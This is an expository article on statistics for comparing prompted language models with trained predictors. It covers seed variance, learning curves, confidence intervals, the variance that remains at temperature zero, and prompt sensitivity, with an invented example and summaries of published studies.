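# Reporting seed variance and training-size sensitivity when comparing prompted language models with trained predictors

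## Prompted models, trained predictors and what varies between runs

People who want a computer to make the same judgement thousands of times, such as whether a product review is favourable or whether a survey respondent owns a home, can do it in two broad ways. They can fit a model to labelled examples, which produces a trained predictor. This term covers everything from logistic regression to a language model fine-tuned on the task. Or they can use a prompted model, which is a language model whose weights they leave unchanged and whose input describes the task, perhaps with a few worked examples. Many papers run both on the same test items and report the gap, meaning the trained predictor's score minus the prompted model's. The gap is often only a few points.

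In an invented example, a team trains a classifier on 500 labelled reviews, and it gets 84% of 1,000 test reviews right. The team then writes a prompt for a language model, which gets 81% on the same test reviews. Each score comes from one run, meaning one complete execution of a method, from drawing the data or calling the model to the final score. The team then collects four more sets of 500 labels, retrains on each, and scores 82%, 85%, 81% and 83%. It also writes four more prompts, none obviously worse than the first, and scores 84%, 80%, 82% and 78%. The paper could have reported any of the five trained runs and any of the five prompted ones. Of the 25 possible pairings, the classifier is ahead in 18, level in 3 and behind in 4, and the gap ranges from 7 percentage points in its favour to 3 against.

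*Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) compares prompted models with trained predictors at working out why one scientific paper cites another. On a benchmark with six possible reasons and 92 test items, the best prompted model scored 0.617 on macro-F1, an average over classes of a score that combines precision and recall. The trained predictor was a small classifier on top of a frozen SciBERT, a language model for scientific text. Across five seeds (a seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so fixes the random choices drawn from it), its scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.709. A single seed could therefore have put the classifier nine points ahead of the prompted model or two points behind it. When Bezerra and Amancio also fine-tuned part of the underlying language model, even the worst of five runs of their strongest predictor scored 0.639,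 still ahead of the prompted model. The 0.617 was also the best of several settings with different numbers of worked examples, which if anything favors prompting.

### A curve and a flat line

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) treats a prompted model as a fixed rule f that turns a description of an item into a prediction. Its expected error on new items, e(f), does not depend on the number of labelled examples, n. A learning algorithm instead takes a dataset D of n examples and returns a rule. Because D is a random draw, the rule is random too, so the algorithm's expected error at size n is an average over both possible training sets and new items. Plotted against n, this error normally falls, forming the learning curve, while the prompted model's error is a horizontal line. (On a plot of scores, the curve rises instead.) The point where they cross is the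 basis of the equivalent sample size, the number of labelled examples the algorithm needs to match the prompted model.

The invented 84% is the classifier's score when trained on 500 labels. With 50 labels the same classifier might fall well short of 81%, and with 5,000 it might be far ahead. A claim that the trained model beats the prompted one is therefore incomplete without the number of training labels.

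Measured learning curves are much rougher than textbook ones. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares a supervised predictor, trained on 25 to about 1,000 examples, with a method that needs no labels because it uses the language model's own token probabilities. It scores both by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen, one of the three language models, the supervised predictor scores 0.757 with 25 examples, 0.511 with 50 and 0.620 with about 1,000, while the label-free method scores 0.714. Taken at face value, the supervised predictor beats the label-free method with 25 examples but not with about 1,000. The paper attributes the early scores to high variance, which is surely right, since adding 25 examples is unlikely to make a predictor that much worse.

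The line is also flat only if no labels were used to write or choose the prompt. A prompt with sixteen worked examples has used sixteen labels. A team that tries twenty prompts on a labelled development set of 2,000 items and keeps the best one has used 2,000 labels. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that results for prompts with a few examples are optimistic when the prompt is chosen using a large development set.

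### Where the variation comes from

For trained predictors, the standard account is *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), which treats a benchmark score as a single realisation of a random variable. Its pipeline first searches for hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that training itself does not fit, and then trains a model with the settings it found. Chance enters at both stages. The score depends on the training draw, meaning which n examples the team happened to label out of all those it might have labelled. It also depends on initialisation, the random starting values of the weights, and on data order, because training adjusts the weights after each small batch. Some training recipes add more randomness by switching off units or altering the inputs. The hyperparameter search varies too, since random search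 samples its settings and grid search uses an arbitrary range and step size that another team would have chosen differently. In the paper's experiments, resampling the data moved scores more than any other source of variation, but the design changed the training and test examples together, so this finding does not isolate the effect of the training draw.

A prompted model has no training run, but its observed score can still vary between evaluations. The model usually picks each next token at random from a probability distribution, so a second call can end in a different answer. Its expected score is fixed for a given prompt and set of sampling settings.

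Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the likeliest token, which removes the randomness of sampling but not all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the rest to how providers serve models. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the server's load changes, which the sender can't see or control.

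Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words will not score the same. If a prompt includes worked examples, their choice and order matter too. Bezerra and Amancio review earlier work which found that order alone can change accuracy by tens of points on some tasks. They faced a version of this problem themselves, since using three worked examples for six classes left half the classes without one. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with one sampled answer per prompt, a researcher can mistake sampling luck for an effect of the prompt.

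*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompt wordings as random draws from a pool of equally valid wordings, but treats the language model and temperature as fixed because researchers choose them on purpose. This seems right, because changing the model changes the method, while switching to an equivalent wording does not. The training size n should likewise be set deliberately, since it defines the comparison.

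Finally, the choice of test items affects both the prompted model's score and the trained predictor's. A different, equally good set of 1,000 reviews would have changed both scores, probably in the same direction, because sarcastic reviews are hard for both models.

### Spread, precision and pairing

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of single runs from their mean. The five trained runs, 84, 82, 85, 81 and 83, have a mean of 83, and

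SD = √[(1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4] = 1.6 points.

The divisor is 4 and not 5 because, as *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains, the mean came out of the same five numbers. The standard error (SE) is the uncertainty of the mean itself:

SE = 1.6 / √5 = 0.7 points.

*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that the standard deviation (SD) describes how scattered the data are, while the standard error (SE) describes how precisely they estimate the mean. With more runs, the SE shrinks and the SD approaches its true value. A table entry such as "83 ± 0.7" is therefore hard to interpret unless the table specifies whether 0.7 is the SD or the SE.

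A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions of the whole exercise, 95% of such ranges would contain the true mean. For large samples it is the mean plus or minus 1.96 SE. Five runs are not a large sample, and the multiplier rises to 2.78:

83 ± 2.78 × 0.7 = 81.0 to 85.0.

Error bars of one standard error (SE) give much less confidence than they appear to. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* calculates that they correspond to a 68% confidence interval for large samples and only a 58% interval for three observations.

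The same tools apply to test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the reader to imagine that the items are a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. When M items are each right or wrong, the SE of an accuracy p is √[p(1 − p)/M], which comes to 1.2 points for either method in the invented case. Treat the two scores as unrelated and the SE of the gap is 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 6.3 and takes in zero. But the scores are related, since both methods answered the same reviews. A paired comparison analyses the differences item by item. Suppose the classifier alone was right on 90 reviews and the prompted model alone on 60, and on the other 850 they were both right or both wrong. Then

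SE of the gap = √[(0.150 − 0.030²) / 1,000] = 1.2 points,

and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4. The information was there all along, and the unpaired calculation threw it away.

### Splitting the variance

The runs and the items each contribute to the uncertainty, and the law of total variance says how the contributions add. Write S for the score of one run and T for the test set it used. Then

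Var(S) = E[Var(S | T)] + Var(E[S | T]).

The total variance of the score equals the variance between runs on the same test set, averaged over test sets, plus the variance of the method's mean score between test sets. The square root of the first term is run-to-run variation, and the square root of the second is test-item variation.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same law to single questions and shows by example why the second term survives when the first is zero. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers when asked again, so rerunning them would show no variation. Yet the number of questions that A answers correctly has an SD of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 over different draws of 100 questions, so a lead of two means very little. The model's sampling can also contribute more variance than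 the items. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1, a single right-or-wrong answer has variance 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from the model's sampling and 1/12 from the items.

The question-level version does not carry over directly to trained predictors. When a prompted model samples its answers independently, lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out over many items. In a training run, one fit decides all the answers, so a bad fit hurts many of them together. Wang notes that averaging question-level variances is therefore valid for sampling seeds but not for training seeds. Prompt wording also affects every item at once, and *Brittlebench* (2026) accordingly splits the variance into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation. In simulations by Messing, confidence intervals that left out the variation from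 choices such as wording got worse as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the omitted variation stayed the same size.

### Three claims that sound alike

In the invented example, one run of the trained classifier beat one run of the prompted model, with 840 correct answers to 810. From the paired interval, the team can also conclude that this particular fitted classifier would probably beat this particular prompt on similar reviews. That may be all the team needs if it is going to ship exactly that classifier.

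The claim that training on 500 labels beats prompting on these items is about methods, and a difference between two individual models cannot establish it. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained 100,000 copies of the same neural network for each of seven text-labelling tasks, varying only the random numbers. They split the copies into two groups and tested pairs across the groups as though they came from different methods. A fair test of the methods should have found a significant difference in about 5% of pairs, but they found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. The significance test correctly detected differences between the fitted models, but only repeated runs can support a claim about the methods.

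The broadest claim is that one method beats the other on the task, meaning on reviews in general, and it requires treating both the runs and the items as samples from larger populations. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define the two targets for prompted models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe. The narrower target is sometimes the right one. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where no other questions matter. Most researchers want to make the broader claim, but many have done only the work needed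 for the narrower one.

Even the broader claim, with runs and items both in the interval, can be wrong, because repeated runs measure variance and can't expose a bias they all share. If the language model's pretraining text included the 1,000 reviews and their star ratings, all five prompts would score too high, and fifty prompts would give a smaller SE around the same inflated mean. Duplicates between the training pool and the test set inflate a classifier's scores in the same way. The remedy is to change the test data. Gao and colleagues emphasise outcomes from after their language models' documented training cutoffs, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST has started to evaluate models on blind datasets. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) uses 24 established tabular datasets alongside 8 from after the cutoff, and also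 tests whether the language models can recognise the established datasets and fill in their cells. This test flagged 2 of the 24 as likely leaks.

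## Deciding what each training seed changes

The spread of five runs reflects only what differed between them. If all five used the same training set, their SD does not measure how much the choice of training set matters. "Mean and SD over five seeds" can therefore describe very different experiments, so a team has to decide what the seed will change before training starts.

### From a list of random choices to a claim

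The first step is to list everything a seed could change. For the invented review classifier, that includes the sample of 500 reviews, their split into training and validation sets (validation examples are labelled and held back for choosing settings), the hyperparameter search, the initial weights and the data order. The list depends on the kind of model, and *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) gives one for each family it tests. For logistic regression and similar statistical models, the seed affects only the shuffling of the training data and, in random forests, the random selection of examples and features. For BERT and related models, it also affects the initial weights, which units are randomly switched off during training, and the scheduling of operations on the graphics processor.

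For each item, the team then asks whether its claim should still hold if that choice had come out differently. "Training on 500 labels beats prompting" is meant to cover any 500 labels sampled the same way, so the sample has to vary between runs. If everyone in a field uses the same public training set, a team can reasonably keep it fixed and limit the claim to that set. If the recipe includes a hyperparameter search, another team will get different settings, so the search should vary too. A learning rate prescribed by the recipe stays the same in every run.

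Giving each source of randomness its own seed, derived from the run number, lets the team hold one source fixed while varying the others. Two quick checks catch most mistakes. The first is to change the seed and see whether it changes what the team intended, such as the training examples, the initial weights and the chosen settings. The second is to run twice with the same seed, which shows how much variation the seed does not control. Bouthillier and colleagues did this 200 times per task to measure numerical noise.

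### Four options

| The seed changes | What the SD measures | What the claim can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation, data order and other randomness inside training | Luck in fitting one training set | This training set, with these hyperparameters |
| The training draw as well | Luck in fitting, plus luck in which n examples the team labelled | Any n examples from the same source, with these hyperparameters |
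| The hyperparameter search as well | Luck in the whole training procedure | The recipe, as another team would run it |
| The whole dataset, including test items | Run-to-run and test-item variation together | The task, as far as the data source represents it |

Varying the training draw requires a labelled pool much larger than n. Two random samples of 500 from a pool of 600 share about 83% of their examples, so runs trained on them vary less than runs on separate samples would. A team with only 500 labels can resample them with replacement (bootstrapping), but each resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, which usually lowers the scores a little.

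Regenerating the whole dataset makes sense when the data come from a simulator, or when the team re-splits one dataset into new training and test parts for every run. The square of the resulting SD estimates the total variance from the earlier formula, but one run per split is not enough to separate the two terms. The team also needs to score the prompted model on the same new test items each time. This takes little extra work, because the team can collect the model's answers for every item once and look them up for each split.

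The first option is sometimes useless, as with logistic regression. With a fixed training set and the usual penalty on large weights, logistic regression has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting point. Yuan and Zobel trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes with 100 seeds each on two text-classification tasks, and the SD was 0.000 on every metric. Random forests, which use randomness in training, had SDs between 0.001 and 0.012. If the invented classifier is a logistic regression, rerunning it on the first 500 labels would give 84% every time, whereas the five separate label sets gave an SD of 1.6 points. Reporting "84.0 ± 0.0 over five seeds" would be accurate but would not show whether a classifier trained on another 500 labels would also beat the prompt, so each seed for a logistic regression has to draw a new training set.

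### Why more randomness can give a better estimate

Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources on five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two text tasks with the language model BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule. They fixed reasonable hyperparameters, then varied one source at a time over 200 runs. Resampling the data produced the most variance. Initialisation usually produced less than half as much, about the same as data order. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three methods, and on average these produced about as much variance as initialisation. The sources interact, so their variances do not add up to the total.

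Each resample also changed the test items. On the three classification tasks, the SD from resampling was close to √[p(1 − p)/M], the SD expected from the size of the test set alone. Much of the "data" variance was therefore test-item variation, and a paired comparison on fixed test items removes part of it. A team has to measure on its own task how much the training draw alone matters.

Their more surprising result concerns cost. The ideal way to estimate a method's average score is to repeat everything in every run, including the search. With 10 runs and a search of 50 trials, that takes about 500 training runs. The cheap alternative is to search once and reuse the settings, which takes about 60. But runs that reuse one set of hyperparameters also share whatever luck went into choosing it, so their scores are correlated. If V is the variance of a single run, ρ the average correlation between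 two runs and R the number of runs, then

Var(mean) = V/R + [(R − 1)/R] × ρ × V.

The first term shrinks as the team adds runs, while the second approaches ρV. Suppose V is 4 (an SD of 2 points) and ρ is 0.5. The mean of ten independent runs would have an SE of 0.6 points. With correlated runs, the SE would be 1.5 for ten runs and still 1.4 for a thousand. The team would not see this larger SE in its results, because correlated runs lie closer together than independent ones. The SD among the ten correlated runs would be about 1.4, and dividing by √10 gives an apparent SE of about 0.45, less than a third of the true figure.

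Making the runs differ in more ways lowers ρ. Bouthillier and colleagues compared three versions of the single-search design, each with up to 100 runs. When they varied only the initialisation, which they describe as the predominant practice, the mean was never more precise than that of 2 ideal runs. When they varied only the data split, it matched 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When they varied everything except the search, it matched between 2 and 100. Each version took 21 hours, so the added variation improved precision without extra compute, while the 100 ideal runs took 1,070 hours.

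The single-search design reduces compute by a factor of 51, but it does not always perform as well as the ideal design. On the worst task, 100 runs of its best version were equivalent to only about 2 ideal runs. A team that has the compute for only one search should randomise everything else and state that it searched once. For a logistic regression on 500 reviews, a full search takes seconds, so there is no reason to use the single-search design.

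### How much fine-tuned language models vary

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds each on twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of English language-understanding tests. They trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large, but for Llama3.2-3B they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The training sets stayed fixed, so the study belongs in the first row of the table above. They call their measure of spread "variance", but the formula takes a square root, so the numbers are SDs.

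They also measured agreement between runs, which they call consistency: the share of test items on which two runs of the same model give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of the ten runs. Five of the tasks show the range, with all figures in percent or percentage points:

| Task | RoBERTa-large accuracy | SD | Agreement | Llama3.2-3B accuracy | SD | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
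| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.00 | 0.06 | 95.57 | 89.37 | 0.09 | 96.63 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.34 | 0.89 | 92.89 | 84.02 | 0.56 | 90.34 |
| WiC (word senses) | 68.57 | 2.77 | 80.36 | 68.71 | 1.58 | 85.86 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.05 | 7.35 | 86.79 | 72.49 | 1.62 | 81.10 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.00 | 16.83 | 64.88 | 84.20 | 5.17 | 86.80 |

The SD for one model ranges across tasks from under 0.1 points to nearly 17, so the SD on one task is not a reliable estimate for another. Training-set size explains only some of this variation, with a correlation of −0.39 between size and SD for RoBERTa-large. A large SD may also come from an outlying run rather than a smooth spread of scores. For example, nine BoolQ runs at 85.5% and one at 61.0% would give exactly the mean and SD in the table. Other sets of scores would too, but a failed fine-tuning run tends to answer "yes"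 every time, which would score close to 61%. Listing the individual scores would show whether this happened.

Agreement between runs can be low even when accuracy hardly changes. On QQP, the SD of RoBERTa-large's accuracy is 0.06 points, yet two runs disagree on more than 4% of the items. On BoolQ, Llama's accuracy varies far less than RoBERTa's, but its runs agree with one another less often. Bui and colleagues also report how often both runs are right. For tasks with two possible answers, this share adds no information beyond accuracy and agreement. Exactly one run is right whenever two runs disagree, so the share equals the accuracy minus half the disagreement. For MRPC that is 90.34 − 7.11/2 = 86.79, the figure they report. They read the difference between this share and agreement as a sign that consistent answers are not always correct.

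Refitting the classifier therefore changes which items it gets right and the prompted model gets wrong. In the invented example, only the classifier was right on 90 reviews, and only the prompted model was right on 60. A second fit with the same 84% accuracy could produce quite different counts, and so a different paired interval.

Yuan and Zobel found much larger variation. They trained transformers, including BERT and XLNet, with 100 seeds on sentiment analysis, fake-news detection and yes-or-no questions. On the sentiment task, the F1 score had an SD of 0.111 for BERT and 0.209 for XLNet. They note that researchers in their field have presented differences under 0.02 as improvements. Bootstrapping the test items for single fitted models gave much smaller SDs. One BERT fit scored 0.96 on sentiment with a bootstrap SD of 0.006, while the mean over 100 seeds was 0.83. A bootstrap interval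 from that fit would have been narrow and well above the method's average.

These SDs are probably higher than a careful team would see. Yuan and Zobel trained every model on a task with the same learning rate instead of tuning it for each one. Their RoBERTa averaged 64% on BoolQ, where 59% of the answers are "true", so many of the fits had barely learned the task. They reply that anyone who objects to the lack of tuning is defending the choice of a seed after seeing the results. But a team can tune a learning rate without choosing a seed, and a bad learning rate is a well-known cause of failed runs. T5, another transformer, had an F1 SD of only 0.020 on the same questions. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning is unreliable when the learning rate isn't tuned, but weaker evidence about tuned models.

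### An SD of exactly zero

In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) prompts a language model with a yes-or-no question about each possible label of a document and turns the model's probabilities into decisions with a threshold. The model's weights stay fixed and its calculations are deterministic. The seed only determines which 200 labelled examples go into the validation slice used to set the threshold and related options.

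Over three seeds, the score was 26.61 ± 0.00 on a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments and 48.77 ± 0.00 on a dataset of human-rights cases. Kumar calls these results "perfectly seed-stable" and explains that all three slices led to the same settings. This is plausible because the search considers only nine thresholds and six values of one other setting. But the zeros measure only the variation from the calibration step. When Kumar reworded the question on the human-rights cases, the score ranged from 40.6 to 48.8 across four versions, so 0.00 understates the method's uncertainty.

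The same seeds did matter on a dataset of Reuters news stories. The headline score of 80.5 came from one seed, and the mean over three seeds was 78.1 with an SD of 2.7. The strongest competing method that needed no training on the task scored 77.0, so averaging over seeds cuts the lead from 3.5 points to 1.1. Kumar reports both figures and describes the smaller difference as within seed noise.

### Seeds on one side only

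The gap between a trained predictor and a prompted language model depends on both scores, so repeating the runs for only one of them leaves out part of the uncertainty. In the invented example, the mean of the five training runs has an SE of 0.7 points. The five prompts have an SD of 2.2 points, so their mean has an SE of 1.0. These combine to a run-to-run SE of 1.2 points for the gap, and a team that repeated only the training would report a little over half of that.

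In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal activity to choose the worked examples for its prompt. They report gains of 2 to 3 accuracy points over the strongest baseline. In an appendix, they repeat the method with three seeds, which change the labelled examples it learns from. The standard deviations range from 0.53 to 2.60 points across tasks and models, so some are about as large as the gains. The baselines kept "their own default protocols", and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a matched comparison remains to be done.

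How much this matters depends on the baseline. Picking the examples most similar to the question involves no chance once the pool is fixed, so its missing SD may be zero under that design. Chance does affect random selection and the learned retriever, a competing method that trains a small model to choose examples. With four worked examples on the smaller language model, PULSE averages 77.34% over four classification tasks and the learned retriever 77.27%. Hao and colleagues count this as a higher average for PULSE, but without repeated runs of the retriever, a lead of 0.07 points cannot show which method is better.

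The remedy is to list the random choices in both methods and vary the corresponding ones in each. The lists will differ, but if one method gets new data draws, the other needs them too, even if it has no other random choices.

### Choosing the best seed

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, made the problem famous by training a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The mean accuracy was 90.02% with an SD of 0.23, and single runs ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The title is a joke about tuning the seed. The best run was 3.5 SDs above the mean, which is no more than chance would produce among 10,000 draws from a bell curve. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned text models with five seeds in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, an earlier version of the published GLUE study.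 None of the seeds did best across tasks, including 42, which has a reputation for being lucky.

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2024) tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths and split the test images into two halves of 5,000. If some seeds produced better models, runs that scored well on one half would also score well on the other. For the longest training, the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, and the best run on the first half did not beat it at all. Jordan estimates that the SD of these networks' accuracy was 0.15 points on the test set but only 0.03 on unlimited new images of the same kind, so their differences were mostly due to chance in how they scored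 on the particular test images.

Seeds matter when training is less stable. After 4 passes through the data, the two SDs were 0.56 and 0.52, so some of those networks really were better than others. Jordan also finds that fine-tuned runs of BERT-large differ a lot in true quality, while runs of BERT-base differ little. It is therefore sensible to train BERT-large several times and keep the best run, provided that the team chooses it on validation data. One run of this method then includes training all the models and picking one, and the validation labels count towards n.

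Choosing on the test data inflates the score in either case. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 SDs above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. In the invented example, the best classifier run scored 85%, 4 points above the five prompts' mean of 81%, while the classifier and prompt means differ by 2 points.

Picard points out that researchers also scan seeds implicitly when they keep adjusting and rerunning their code, even if the adjustments make no real difference. If they keep whichever version scored highest on the test items, part of its lead is luck. To avoid this, a team can make those choices on validation data, run the final comparison with fresh seeds, and report the results for all of them.

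## Measuring how much the prompted model varies

Even at temperature zero, a prompted model's score changes a little when the same calls are repeated, and it usually changes much more with a different prompt. Because a prompted model has no training seed, teams often call it once per test item at temperature zero and report the score as if it had no variance.

### Why the same request gets different answers

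The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding errors that depend on the server's batch size. A graphics processor splits each long sum among its cores, and changing the batch size can change the split, which slightly shifts the next token's probabilities. This changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied, but the rest of the answer can then change too.

Thinking Machines measured how much a prompted model's output varies by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

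Answers to the same prompt vary because other users' requests change the batch size, which changes how the server splits its sums. Many engineers had attributed the variation to the processor's cores finishing in an unpredictable order. But repeating the same multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to split sums the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewrite slowed a speed test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

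A team that runs its own model can therefore remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix for SGLang, a program for serving language models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) reduce the rounding itself by calculating in 32-bit precision. A team that uses a hosted model has no such control. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, and notes that hosted services currently offer no stronger guarantee.

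Some services accept a seed, which fixes the random draws that pick each token. At temperature zero there are no draws, so the seed has no effect. At higher temperatures the seed fixes the draws, but the probabilities still shift with the batch size. If a token's probability moves from 0.6001 to 0.5999, a draw of 0.6000 picks that token the first time and a different one the second. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts and found them negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

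The effect on an overall score is therefore small when the answer is a short label and the model is confident about most items. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that answers at temperature zero vary only on a handful of items where two options are almost equally likely. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 invented reviews are so close that each answer is effectively a coin toss. The number of these the model gets right has an SD of √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2 reviews, or 0.2 points on the whole test set. Scores across the five prompts in the invented example had an SD of 2.2 points, about ten times as much.

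A real measurement gives figures of the same order. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026), in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, ran five language models five times each at temperature zero, on samples of roughly 300 to 800 websites. The SD of each score was at most 0.4 points when the models saw only the web address, and at most 0.8 when they could also visit the site. Bozzolan and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, where the load is probably steadier than on a commercial service, so a hosted model may vary more.

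Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated requests at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Most of the words still overlapped, and a reworded explanation can end in the same label. Reasoning models are more susceptible because they write out a long chain of steps before answering, and an early difference can grow along the chain. *M-GATE* cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few points across repeated runs at fixed settings, most of all for reasoning models.

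Temperature zero also changes what the score measures. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1, averaging many calls with normal sampling leaves a variance of 1/12 per question. On true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero is always right where its chance exceeds one half and always wrong elsewhere, so the variance is 1/4 however many calls the team makes. The mean can change too. *GYROval* cites a case of Miller's in which it rises from 2/3 to 3/4. That would happen, for instance, if the chances ranged evenly from 1/3 to 1, since three quarters of them would then exceed one half. A team should treat the temperature as a setting that affects accuracy, like a learning rate.

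### The other sources by size

Most of the evidence on what else affects the score comes from three studies. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) used six language models to sort 428 software issue reports into three classes, with three prompts and three calls per report. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight different sets of worked examples on each of three benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reran small reasoning models on mathematics problems with many sampling seeds. The table lists effects roughly from largest to smallest, with repeated calls last because their effect depends so much on the size of the test set.

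| What changed | Effect on the score, in points | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Model version (Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, same prompt) | 7 to 11 | Gupta and colleagues |
| One rule removed from the prompt | 1.4 to 11.9 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Worked examples | SD of 2 to 4; 7 to 12 between the best and worst of eight sets | Li and colleagues |
| Evaluation software, including the answer parser | 0 for one model, 4.5 for another | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
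| A "maintainer-voice" version of the prompt | 0 to 3.7 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Repeated sampling, 30 problems | SD of 4.8 for one model | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Repeated sampling, 500 problems | SD of 0.3 for the same model | Hochlehnert and colleagues |

The last two rows describe a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The model's average score was 28.7%. If it had a 28.7% chance of solving each problem independently, the SD of its score would be 8.3 points. Its actual SD was lower because it gets some problems right, and others wrong, on nearly every attempt. Across 20 seeds, scores on this test varied by up to 15 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on benchmarks this small.

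Sampling matters much less for short labels on a few hundred items. In the issue-report study, all three calls gave the same label on 89.5% of reports on average, and the disagreements largely cancelled out in the overall score. Some models, such as GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature, but in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) three runs of the same task all scored close to 96%.

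The effect of wording depends on which prompt changes a team counts as rewording. The largest changes in the issue-report study came from deleting a rule about bugs in upstream libraries. That deletion changes how the prompt defines the task, so a careful team would call it a different method. The "maintainer-voice" variant, apparently a change of persona, is closer to a true rewording, and its effects were smaller. But true rewordings can also affect results, as Kumar's four versions of one yes-or-no question spread over eight points.

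The effect of output format differs between datasets. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) used four prompts asking whether a text argues for a position, against it or neither. Two asked for a word and two for a single letter, and each pair had a brief and an elaborate version. The prompts asking for a word did better on average. The brief letter prompt was markedly unstable on one collection of arguments, while the elaborate letter prompt did poorly on the other. The study also reports that a model's accuracy typically deviates by 2 to 4 points from its average across debate datasets. This is a form of test-item variation and does not measure the size of the prompt effect.

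Li and colleagues found that the best of the eight sets of worked examples significantly beat the worst in every case. But eight sets form 28 pairs, and picking the most extreme pair after seeing the scores will often give a significant result by luck. Two of the three benchmarks also had only 100 items. The SD of 2 to 4 points is more useful, because the gap between best and worst keeps growing as a team tries more sets.

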